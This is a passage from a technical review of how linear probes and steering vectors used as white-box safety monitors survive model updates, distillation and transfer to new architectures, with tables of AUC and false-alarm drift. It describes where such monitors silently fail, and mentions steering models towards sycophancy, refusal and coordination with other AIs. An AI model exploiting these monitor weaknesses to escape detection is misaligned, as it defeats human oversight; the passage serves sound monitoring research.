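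Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reported a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest and applied them to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples selected with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data.

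Tsatsos also computed a safety direction for each version by subtracting the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones, then measured the angle between the old and new directions.

| Base model and successor | Rotation | AUC, old probe on base | AUC, old probe on successor | AUC, new probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
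| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

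The old probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and larger rotations did not go with larger losses. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so a somewhat larger loss is still possible. For the distilled Llama model, the interval extends to a fall of 0.034, and Tsatsos warns that the true interval is wider.

A simple calculation shows why 30 degrees need not matter much. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres are d′ apart. A probe scores each prompt by its position along one direction. If the line between the centres turns away from that direction by an angle θ, the centres are only d′ cos θ apart along it, while the spread stays at 1. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

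AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2).

| Rotation | Separation along the old direction, for d′ = 2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so 30 degrees removes 13 per cent of the separation and 60 degrees removes half.

The direction can also rotate without lowering the old probe's AUC, even though a new probe could then do better. Suppose the centres are 2 apart along the probe's direction, and an update also moves them 1.15 apart at right angles to it. The line between them turns by 30 degrees, but every prompt keeps its old score, so the old probe's AUC stays at 0.92. A new probe could use the added separation to reach 0.95. Something like this may have happened in most of these models. The new probes did better on the successors than the old probes had done on the base models in all eight cases,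 and the old probes were 0.006 to 0.033 behind the new ones.

In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the new probes' separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the angles alone. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so either range could be different for another concept.

The rotation wasn't specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them turned by similar amounts under distillation. The whole space could have moved, but we would need the cosines between the directions to tell whether their arrangement had changed.

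### Where the two studies agree

The two studies mostly agree on XSTest. Duan's XSTest probes lost a median of only 0.005, and most of the large losses were in other concepts. Tsatsos tested no probe for personal information, so the favourable result shouldn't be extended to that concept.

XSTest probes can also fail. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) introduces a probe that uses an activation's distances to fixed examples, and compares it with ordinary probes. After refusal training on only 256 or 512 examples, ordinary XSTest probes for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUC on average across layers. Compression alone caused no comparable drop. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to how much probes will degrade, since DeepSeek's distillation used far more examples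 and harmed the probes less.

The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Tsatsos selected the layer that best separated safe from unsafe prompts, as a developer would, but Duan's figures pool six layers. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that AUC moved by at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected but fell by up to 0.106 at others. With weaker regularisation, which lets a probe fit its training examples more closely, the largest fall was 0.157. Duan's rates may therefore be too pessimistic for a carefully built alarm.

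But layers aren't the whole explanation. In Tsatsos's models, a simpler probe built from the difference between the class averages lost at most 0.030 at any layer. Duan also used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos used the average over the last eight tokens of plain text. The choice of tokens could matter too, since Laubrock's probes transferred much worse at the position that produces the answer than at the text. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same updates.

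Probes may also remain stable after an update because they respond to wording. A probe that mostly detects alarming language could remain stable and still be a poor detector of harmful intent. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, far below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the corresponding classifier reached 0.640 and the probes only 0.669 to 0.840.

### Information that moved and information that was lost

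When an old probe fails on a new version, training a new probe on that version helps to show whether the information was erased or only moved. If the new probe does as well as the old one once did, the information is still there in a different place. Duan retrained probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98.1 per cent of the lost AUC, so in most of these cases fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it.

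*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found a less complete recovery during reinforcement learning. The study examined checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model as it learned to write code. Each prompt listed pairs of words, added distracting text and then asked for the partner of one word. A probe on the final position had to identify the right partner.

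| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen on the base model | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Retrained at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

It is safe to conclude only that the old probe had become less suited to the later versions, beyond any loss that affected both probes. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the 0.072 as information the model lost and the other 0.078 as information that only moved. A retrained linear probe can miss information that has taken a nonlinear form, and its accuracy depends on how many examples it was trained on. The 0.072 is also uncertain, because another measurement of retrained probes on the same training run showed no clear trend.

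Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the old probes on checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. The checkpoints' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Because the activations had barely changed, the result doesn't show whether probes survive a larger change.

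Some probes also keep working through long stretches of pre-training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a checkpoint would answer a question correctly, because running the full tests took far longer. Their best design was a small transformer that received activations from all layers. They compared it with a probe built with LoRA.

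| Probe and model | AUC where trained | AUC at the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, OLMo 3 7B, after 200,000 steps | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Small transformer, Apertus 8B, after 400,000 steps | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| LoRA probe, OLMo 3 7B, after 200,000 steps | 0.674 | 0.568 |

For comparison, a small transformer trained on the final Apertus checkpoint reached 0.786 there. The small transformer's success doesn't extend to linear probes, which averaged only 0.581 even on the checkpoint they were trained on.

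Liu and colleagues infer that the link between activations and correct answers is an invariant property of the model's architecture. A simpler explanation is that the same questions stay hard from one checkpoint to the next. A probe that detects difficulty would then transfer between checkpoints without measuring much about what each one has learned.

Their test on a deliberately damaged model fits the simpler explanation. When they added random noise to the weights, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's predictions fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe could still rank the questions, with an AUC of 0.760, but it badly overestimated how many the damaged model would get right.

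### Repairing a probe without labels

If the information has only moved, the old probe can work again after realignment, which needs no labelled examples. Duan's procedure is as follows.

1. Take unlabelled prompts that don't appear in the probe's test data. Run the old and new versions on each prompt, and store the pair of activations at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones, so that A h(new) ≈ h(old). One map for each model, update and layer can serve all the probes at that layer.
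3. Leave the old probe unchanged and apply it to A h(new).

Duan tested this on 216 combinations. In 105 of them, the old probe hadn't lost enough accuracy to need a repair, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. Those 111 were 51 of the 54 combinations for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for XSTest.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. The best results were much better than this lenient standard required. For personal information, the best AUCs after realignment were between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. For harmful requests, they were between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

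Duan ran two controls. The first replaced the map with a random rotation. The second shuffled the pairs, so that the map had to match each new activation with the old activation for a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching the two versions' activations for the same prompt.

This means a developer must still be able to run the old version or have stored its activations. It also limits what a developer can learn about relational drift from a successful repair. Unless A is a pure rotation, it can make an old probe work even though the concepts have moved relative to one another. Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't specify how to fit A, so the repairs don't show whether the concepts kept their arrangement.

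### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the new version. The predictors used the type of update, the concept, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and properties of the old activations, such as the distance between the class averages. Duan compared them with lookup tables, which give the average loss in similar cases. For each test, Duan left out one group of results and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC.

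| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One concept | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The learned predictors beat the lookup tables by the margin of 0.05 that Duan had set in advance, except when they had to predict for a new model. The study had only two models, so in that test the predictors learned from just one. A correlation of about 0.7 is good enough to decide which probes to test first, but not to justify leaving a probe untested. When there was time to test only 30 per cent of the combinations, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

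### Unchanged rankings, changed alarm rates

An alarm needs a suitable threshold as well as a good ranking. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, those of harmful requests follow the same distribution shifted up by 2 standard deviations, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests. If an update then shifts all the scores by the same amount, their order and the AUC stay the same, but the alarm can flag very different shares of harmless and harmful requests.

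| Change in all scores | AUC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Up by 1 standard deviation | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |

This failure is common in real updates. Shire and Kim trained probes for harmful requests on the earlier of two publicly released versions, with the threshold set at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and tested them on the later one. After the update, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other seven. Duan's criteria, which depend on AUC, would have flagged none of the 18.

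| Update | AUC before and after | False-alarm rate, relative to before | Harmful requests flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 0.917, 0.911 | 17 times | 40%, 79% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.973, 0.976 | 5.9 times | 71%, 90% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916, 0.916 | 3.2 times | 42%, 57% |
| OLMo 2 7B, the next stage of post-training | 0.986, 0.986 | 1.05 times | 83%, 84% |
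| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.055 times | 74%, 37% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The table's ratio is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data. The last row is more dangerous because the probe missed about half of the harmful requests it used to catch. Similarity scores would not have revealed the problem either. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet false alarms more than tripled.

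Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons, which mostly went from a base model to its chat version. The second nine, mostly between chat versions or later stages of post-training, had the other two increases and the one large fall. Shire and Kim used plain prompts in the first group and chat templates in the second, and the template itself changed in three of the second group's comparisons, so these results don't yet show that later updates are safer.

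Tsatsos's results contain a similar shift. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless in the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones. The study's finding that old probes can be reused therefore applies to how they rank prompts, but not to how often they flag them.

To check an alarm, a developer can run the new version on stored harmless prompts and count how many scores pass the old threshold T. Shire and Kim also estimate the change from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores:

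estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ(new)) / σ(new))] / [1 − Φ((T − μ(old)) / σ(old))]

They tested both methods on 156 combinations of model pair, dataset and layer from the first group. The estimate flagged 91.8 per cent of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and left 89.8 per cent of the rest unflagged. Simply counting did about equally well (93.6 and 88.6 per cent). A rule based on Duan's criteria flagged only 1.9 per cent of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

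Recalculating the threshold from the new scores brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. For this to work, the stored prompts have to resemble the requests the alarm will receive. The new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral model in the first row, the alarm caught 40 per cent of harmful requests before the update and 35 per cent after the correction.

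Realignment is less reliable for keeping a probe's false-alarm rate on target. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map in 27 updates, including nine fine-tunes of their own. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a pure rotation. Regression probably did worse because it reproduces the old activations with too little spread, and false alarms depend on the extreme scores. A developer who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold.

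### Whether the model still uses the concept

If a frozen probe passes all these tests, the concept is still detectable in the activations, but it may no longer affect the model's judgments. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUC, but this didn't guarantee that the models still refused such requests.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that Pythia-1.4B, at the end of pre-training, chose the right partner word in 61 per cent of trials. When the model chose wrongly, a probe still found the right partner 95 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing among the listed words.

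Information can even reach the model's output scores without changing its answer. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses A, but B's score reveals which answer is right. A probe on the activations would also be perfectly accurate, but its accuracy would not show whether the model uses the information to choose.

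Steering gives better evidence. At three checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha took the trials the model got wrong and added a direction, derived from the probe's weights, pointing from the model's answer towards the correct one.

| Training steps | Errors | Corrected by the probe-derived direction | Corrected by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 12 |
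| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 21 |

At 1,000 steps, steering towards the right answer barely outperformed random steering, but at 8,000 steps it corrected most of the errors. Part of this change may be due to using different layers at different checkpoints. The experiment also doesn't show that the later versions use such a direction when answering without steering, only that they can respond to it when researchers add it.

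## Carrying findings over to a model trained from scratch

A model trained from scratch has coordinates that do not correspond to the old model's, and it may also have a different number of layers or activations of a different size. Among the models in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers, while Qwen3.5-9B, from a later generation by the same developer, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096. The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, can also change, in which case positions in the same text no longer match. Someone has to fit a map between two such models before a direction in one can be identified with a direction in the other.

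Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes moved from one of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to the other performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 by adding Llama 2's refusal direction unchanged. The probability of the refusing option in two-option questions fell from 77 to 49 per cent, about what guessing would give.

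In small models, the mismatch may be simple. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that transformers trained from different random starts differ by what looks like a random rotation. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, an SAE from one training run reconstructs another run's activations worse than predicting their average would, but a single fitted rotation corrects this. However, the largest model named in McCann's title has only 70 million parameters, and models from different developers differ by much more than a rotation.

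### Fitting a linear map

1. As in realignment, collect pairs of activations on the same unlabelled texts, but take them from layers at a similar relative depth. If the tokenizers differ, use the last token of each text.
2. Fit one map in each direction: h(new) ≈ M h(old) + b, and h(old) ≈ N h(new) + c.
3. To steer the new model, carry the old direction v forward as Mv. The offset b drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations.
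4. To reuse a probe with weights w, bring the new activation back into the old coordinates. Since w · (N h(new) + c) = (Nᵀw) · h(new) + w · c, the new model's probe is Nᵀw.
5. To reuse an SAE, bring the activation back with N, apply the dictionary, and carry the reconstruction forward with M.

Steering directions and probes need different formulas to carry over to a new model. Suppose an activation (x, y) in the old model corresponds to (10x, y) in the new one. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). But a probe that scores x + y, which is also the vector (1, 1), becomes (0.1, 1), because the first number is now ten times larger. The two results are about 79 degrees apart. They would coincide only if the map between the models were a rotation.

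In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between a smaller and a larger model in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They then fed the small model's mapped activations into the upper layers of the large one. In GPT-2, this hybrid had a loss of 3.08, practically the same as the small model's 3.07 and well above the large model's 2.77. In Gemma 2, the hybrid (3.28) did much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

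A dictionary carried from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion one left as much as 42 per cent of the variance unexplained. One reason is that its features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. A mapped dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. For the larger Pythia model, an SAE that started from the mapped dictionary reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one that started from random values, even including the computation for the map. This saving depends on already having an SAE for the small model, and for small dictionaries the map takes more computation than it saves.

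Some features transferred much better than others. The researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called features that fired on every rewrite structural (such as one for the last comma in a list) and the rest semantic (such as one for food). They then measured how well each feature's estimated contribution to the next word correlated between the two GPT-2 models. Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Findings about harm or truth concern semantic features, so a map's average quality is a poor guide to how well those findings will transfer.

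### One map for several concepts

Huang and colleagues used least squares to fit maps between Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used the maps to carry over steering vectors for eleven concepts. In their main experiment, they fitted each map on the same labelled texts that define the concept it would carry. This is nearly circular, because least squares can match every text exactly when there are fewer texts than dimensions. If the steering vector is an average difference between activations, the mapped vector is then the same as the one computed directly from the new model's activations.

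Their second experiment is stricter because it fits the map on texts about a different concept. These are the shares of harmful answers after steering towards harmfulness. Without steering, the shares were between 0 and 4 per cent.

| Source and target | Target's own vector | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 96% | 96% | 36% |
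| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 100% | 98% | 64% |

One map can therefore work for several concepts, but in four of the six cases the vector lost more than half its effect. Qwen2's vector worked better in Llama 3.1 than Llama 2's did, so sharing a developer gave no advantage here. Over all eleven concepts, the paper's tables contain 108 results. The mapped vector did worse than no steering in 10 of them when the map came from the same concept and in 22 when it came from another. The paper's text gives lower counts, 4 and 17 out of 216.

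### Describing inputs by their distance to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. A researcher chooses k texts as anchors, runs them through each model, and describes every other input by its angle to each anchor:

r(h) = [angle(h, a₁), …, angle(h, aₖ)], where angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

The result always has k numbers, whatever the model's width. In this invented example, the input is a polite request for help breaking into a house.

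| Anchor | Cosine, old model | Angle, old model | Cosine, new model | Angle, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0.17 | 80° | 0.10 | 84° |
| A novelist's violent scene | 0.34 | 70° | 0.41 | 66° |
| A burglary plan | 0.94 | 20° | 0.91 | 25° |

Suppose a probe trained on the old model takes the average of the first two angles, subtracts the third, and raises an alarm if the result is above 30. The request scores 55 in the old model and 50 in the new one, so it triggers the alarm in both. Setting up the probe for the new model took three anchor texts and no labels.

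In their October 2026 tests, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they did not need to match layers. They used 300 or 600 anchors from each task's training data. When they had several old models, they chose the one whose probe worked best on the other labelled models.

| What the probe predicts | AUC, probe trained on the new model | AUC, probe carried over |
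|---|---|---|
| The right answer to an MMLU question | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| The right answer to a TruthfulQA question | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a half-written maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Some carried probes failed completely, which the averages don't show. On TruthfulQA, every probe carried to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. For maths solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, the carried probe had an AUC of 0.524 and a new one about 0.785. In both cases the information was present in the new model, but the old decision rule no longer picked it out. A developer without labels for the new model could not detect this. Losses were also larger when the researchers measured how many cases the probe detected at a 10 per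 cent false-alarm rate.

A probe can transfer well from a small model to a large one but fail in the other direction. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. Even the smaller model's own probe scored only 0.682, so there was little in that model for a probe to detect.

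Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used anchors for steering as well. They described a direction by its cosine with each of 300 anchors, averaged these cosines over several source models, and rebuilt the direction in a new model as a weighted sum of that model's anchor activations. With Mistral as the new model, moving from strong negative to strong positive steering raised the refusal rate by 22, 43 and 46 percentage points on three sets of prompts. A random direction had almost no effect.

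For detection, the average AUC was 0.95 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi but 0.74 for Gemma. Some of the best scores may be inflated. For instance, the toxicity test compared toxic online comments with news articles, which a probe could tell apart by genre. Scores were lower for sentiment (0.88) and emotion (0.77), where both classes came from the same dataset. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by comparing directions they had computed from labelled prompts in all the models, so the procedure was not entirely label-free.

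### A crosscoder for two architectures

A map or a set of anchors carries an existing finding over to the new model. A crosscoder can also reveal concepts that only the new model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which reported the "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in Qwen, adapted crosscoders to compare models with different architectures.

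1. Match up stretches of text that cover the same words in both tokenizers, and collect pairs of activations from the middle layers. The researchers used 100 million pairs.
2. Divide the dictionary into features reserved for model A, features reserved for model B, and shared features. In their main example, 5 per cent of 131,072 features were reserved.
3. Train the crosscoder as usual, but reconstruct A only from A's reserved features and the shared ones, and B only from B's reserved features and the shared ones.
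4. Steer each model with its reserved features to find out which ones affect its behaviour.

Besides the Qwen feature, this turned up one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B.

Reserving features corrects the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared features, but a feature can then be "exclusive" simply because the design forces it to be. In synthetic data with known concepts, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally produced more false positives.

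Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked separately whether features were exclusive to one model. They carried a feature's direction into the other model with a linear map, steered both models, and had a third model rate how similar the effects were. Reserved features had dissimilar effects more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder did. But the effects could also differ because the map carried the direction over badly.

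The shared features can also translate a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. The researchers find the shared features closest to the vector in Llama, then average their counterparts in Qwen, weighted by similarity. A translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original made Llama flatter them. The evidence is mainly example replies, but the vector was a hard test because its cosine similarity with every Llama feature in the dictionary was at most 0.38.

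### Why a closer fit can make a probe worse

Alpman and Altun tested whether the map that best reproduces the old activations is also the best choice for carrying over probes. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gave 30 ordered pairs. They fitted several kinds of map on 600 neutral sentences and carried over probes for harmful requests, unsafe prompts in XSTest, truthful answers and hard maths problems.

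| Map | Cosine between mapped and real activations | AUC of carried probes, average of four tasks | AUC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.806 |
| Rotation after equalising the variances | 0.68 | 0.851 | 0.753 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.738 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.753 |

The rotation had the worst fit but transferred probes best, and this held with more text. With 20,000 sentences, a rotation with rescaling explained 41 per cent of the variance, while the more flexible maps explained 58 to 66 per cent.

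Suppose, for example, that 99 per cent of the variance in the old activations lies along a direction for topic and 1 per cent along a direction for truth. A map that reproduces topic perfectly but loses truth explains 99 per cent of the variance, yet a truth probe applied to its output performs no better than chance. If another map gets 30 per cent of the topic variance wrong but preserves truth, the probe works as well as before, even though the map explains only about 70 per cent of the total variance.

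Real maps usually shrink weak directions rather than lose them. Shrinking a probe's whole score by a constant factor wouldn't change the ranking, but the score adds up many directions, and a map can shrink the weak ones more than the strong ones. The strong ones then dominate the score, even if they have little to do with the concept. In the neutral sentences, 97 per cent of the variance lay in the strongest quarter of directions, while about 40 per cent of the maths probe's squared weight lay outside it. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter seven times as much as the strongest. A rotation can't shrink directions unequally, because it preserves lengths and angles within the subspace it maps.

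The choice of text for fitting the rotation matters because neutral sentences barely vary in truth or harm. When Alpman and Altun fitted the rotation on unlabelled prompts like those in the TruthfulQA test, the AUC rose to 0.857, though some of that gain may come from shared sentence templates. A mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the AUC from 0.781 to 0.887 for detecting unfamiliar prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model.

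The probe that works best on the old model doesn't always work best on the new one. On TruthfulQA, a probe that adjusted for how activations vary within each class fell from an AUC of 0.93 on the old model to 0.81 after transfer, while a probe that used only the difference between the class averages fell from 0.87 to 0.82. On XSTest, the difference between averages stayed at 0.97, while a logistic probe tuned on the old model fell to 0.91.

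With a rotation and this simple probe, Alpman and Altun also did better than Bakker and Louizos's method, which uses class averages in anchor coordinates. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on XSTest, the carried probe caught 81 per cent of unsafe prompts and Bakker and Louizos's method caught 41 per cent. A probe trained on the new model caught 86 per cent. The difference in anchors may explain part of the gap between the two methods, since Bakker and Louizos took anchors from the task itself in their own tests, while Alpman and Altun normally used unrelated sentences.

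Carrying a probe over to a new model saves few labels. A carried probe performed about as well as one trained on the new model with at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest, 19 for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for maths. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts still exist. Transfer is for cases where those texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

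### Whether a concept keeps its role

As with a frozen probe, successful transfer doesn't show that the concept still affects the same judgments. Only some of the studies tested behaviour, and most compared models of different families or sizes rather than successive generations from one developer.

| Study | Models | Detecting the concept | Changing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos | Several families and sizes | Kept 85 to 99% of above-chance AUC, averaged by task | Not tested |
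| Alpman and Altun | Four families | Kept 86 to 99.5% for properties of the input | Preliminary attempts to write mapped activations into the model failed |
| Chen and colleagues | Two sizes within a family | Similar accuracy to a new probe | Changed the language of replies, for some languages only |
| Kim and Han | Five families | AUC of 0.95 in four, 0.74 in Gemma | Raised refusals in Mistral |
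| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 | Not tested | Usually worked, often more weakly with a map from another concept |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama and Qwen | Not tested for the translated vectors | Similar sycophantic replies |

Alpman and Altun's test of sycophancy used probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. Simple probes trained on the new model had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for those carried over from the old model. Logistic probes fell further, from 0.82 to 0.62. The old and new models often changed their answers on different prompts, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A carried probe may therefore pick out prompts on which the old model would change its answer but the new one would not. On one subset of shared prompts, this disagreement explained 98 per cent of the loss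 for the simple probes, though over all 300 prompts most of the loss came from the direction itself.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared detection and steering on the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They carried probes and steering directions from each model to each of the others for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, which gave 12 cases. They adjusted the strength of steering so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUC of the new model's own probes. Carried steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the new model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

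This is a tendency rather than a firm result. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUC also makes probes that start near 1 look better than they are, and the probes did better in only 9 of the 12 when measured by d′. The maps may have caused some of the loss, because they fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text. They also came from ridge regression, which distorted weak directions in Alpman and Altun's tests.

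A perfect score on this steering test would not show that a concept had kept its role, because the test compares the carried direction with the new model's own direction. Both could affect the new model quite differently from how the original direction affected the old one. Huang and colleagues' figures for two generations of Llama suggest that this happens. For two-option questions, the table shows the probability of the answer that fits each concept, before and after steering. The last column uses maps fitted on another concept.

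| Concept | Llama 2, own vector | Llama 3.1, own vector | Llama 3.1, vector from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 30% to 75% | 20% to 32% | 20% to 29% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 75% to 73% | 62% to 91% | 62% to 87% |
| Accepting correction | 64% to 91% | 82% to 90% | 82% to 91% |
| Refusing | 74% to 89% | 77% to 83% | 77% to 80% |

The vector for immediate rewards did nothing useful in Llama 2 but raised the probability by 25 points in Llama 3.1. The vector for coordinating with other AIs had a large effect in Llama 2 and a small one in Llama 3.1. In both cases, the vector carried over from Llama 2 did roughly what Llama 3.1's own vector did, so a successful transfer shows what the direction does in the new model but doesn't show that it kept the role it had in the old one.

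These figures are only suggestive, since the vectors' lengths may differ between the models and some probabilities had little room to rise. The result also depends on the kind of question. In open-ended answers, the vector for immediate rewards did affect Llama 2, raising its score from 2.9 to 4.7 out of 10, while it raised Llama 3.1's score from 3.6 to 7.0.

A researcher can properly compare a concept's role in two models without a map between them. The researcher computes the concept's direction separately in each model from the same labelled texts, sets the strengths so that both directions disturb neutral text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and compares how far each direction moves the same judgments.

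## Deciding which findings to re-test after an update

After an update, a team may have dozens of findings to re-test and time for only a few. The new training data can help the team choose which to re-test first, because training changes a feature mainly when the feature is active, and changes it more when the new task needs it for something else. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) derive this from a small, exactly solvable model in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*.

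### Features and their readers

In the feature-reader model, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of concept i in the input. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Each task has its own reader w, which turns the activation into a prediction, ŷ = w · h. Training on a new task changes the feature directions and the new task's reader, but not the old readers.

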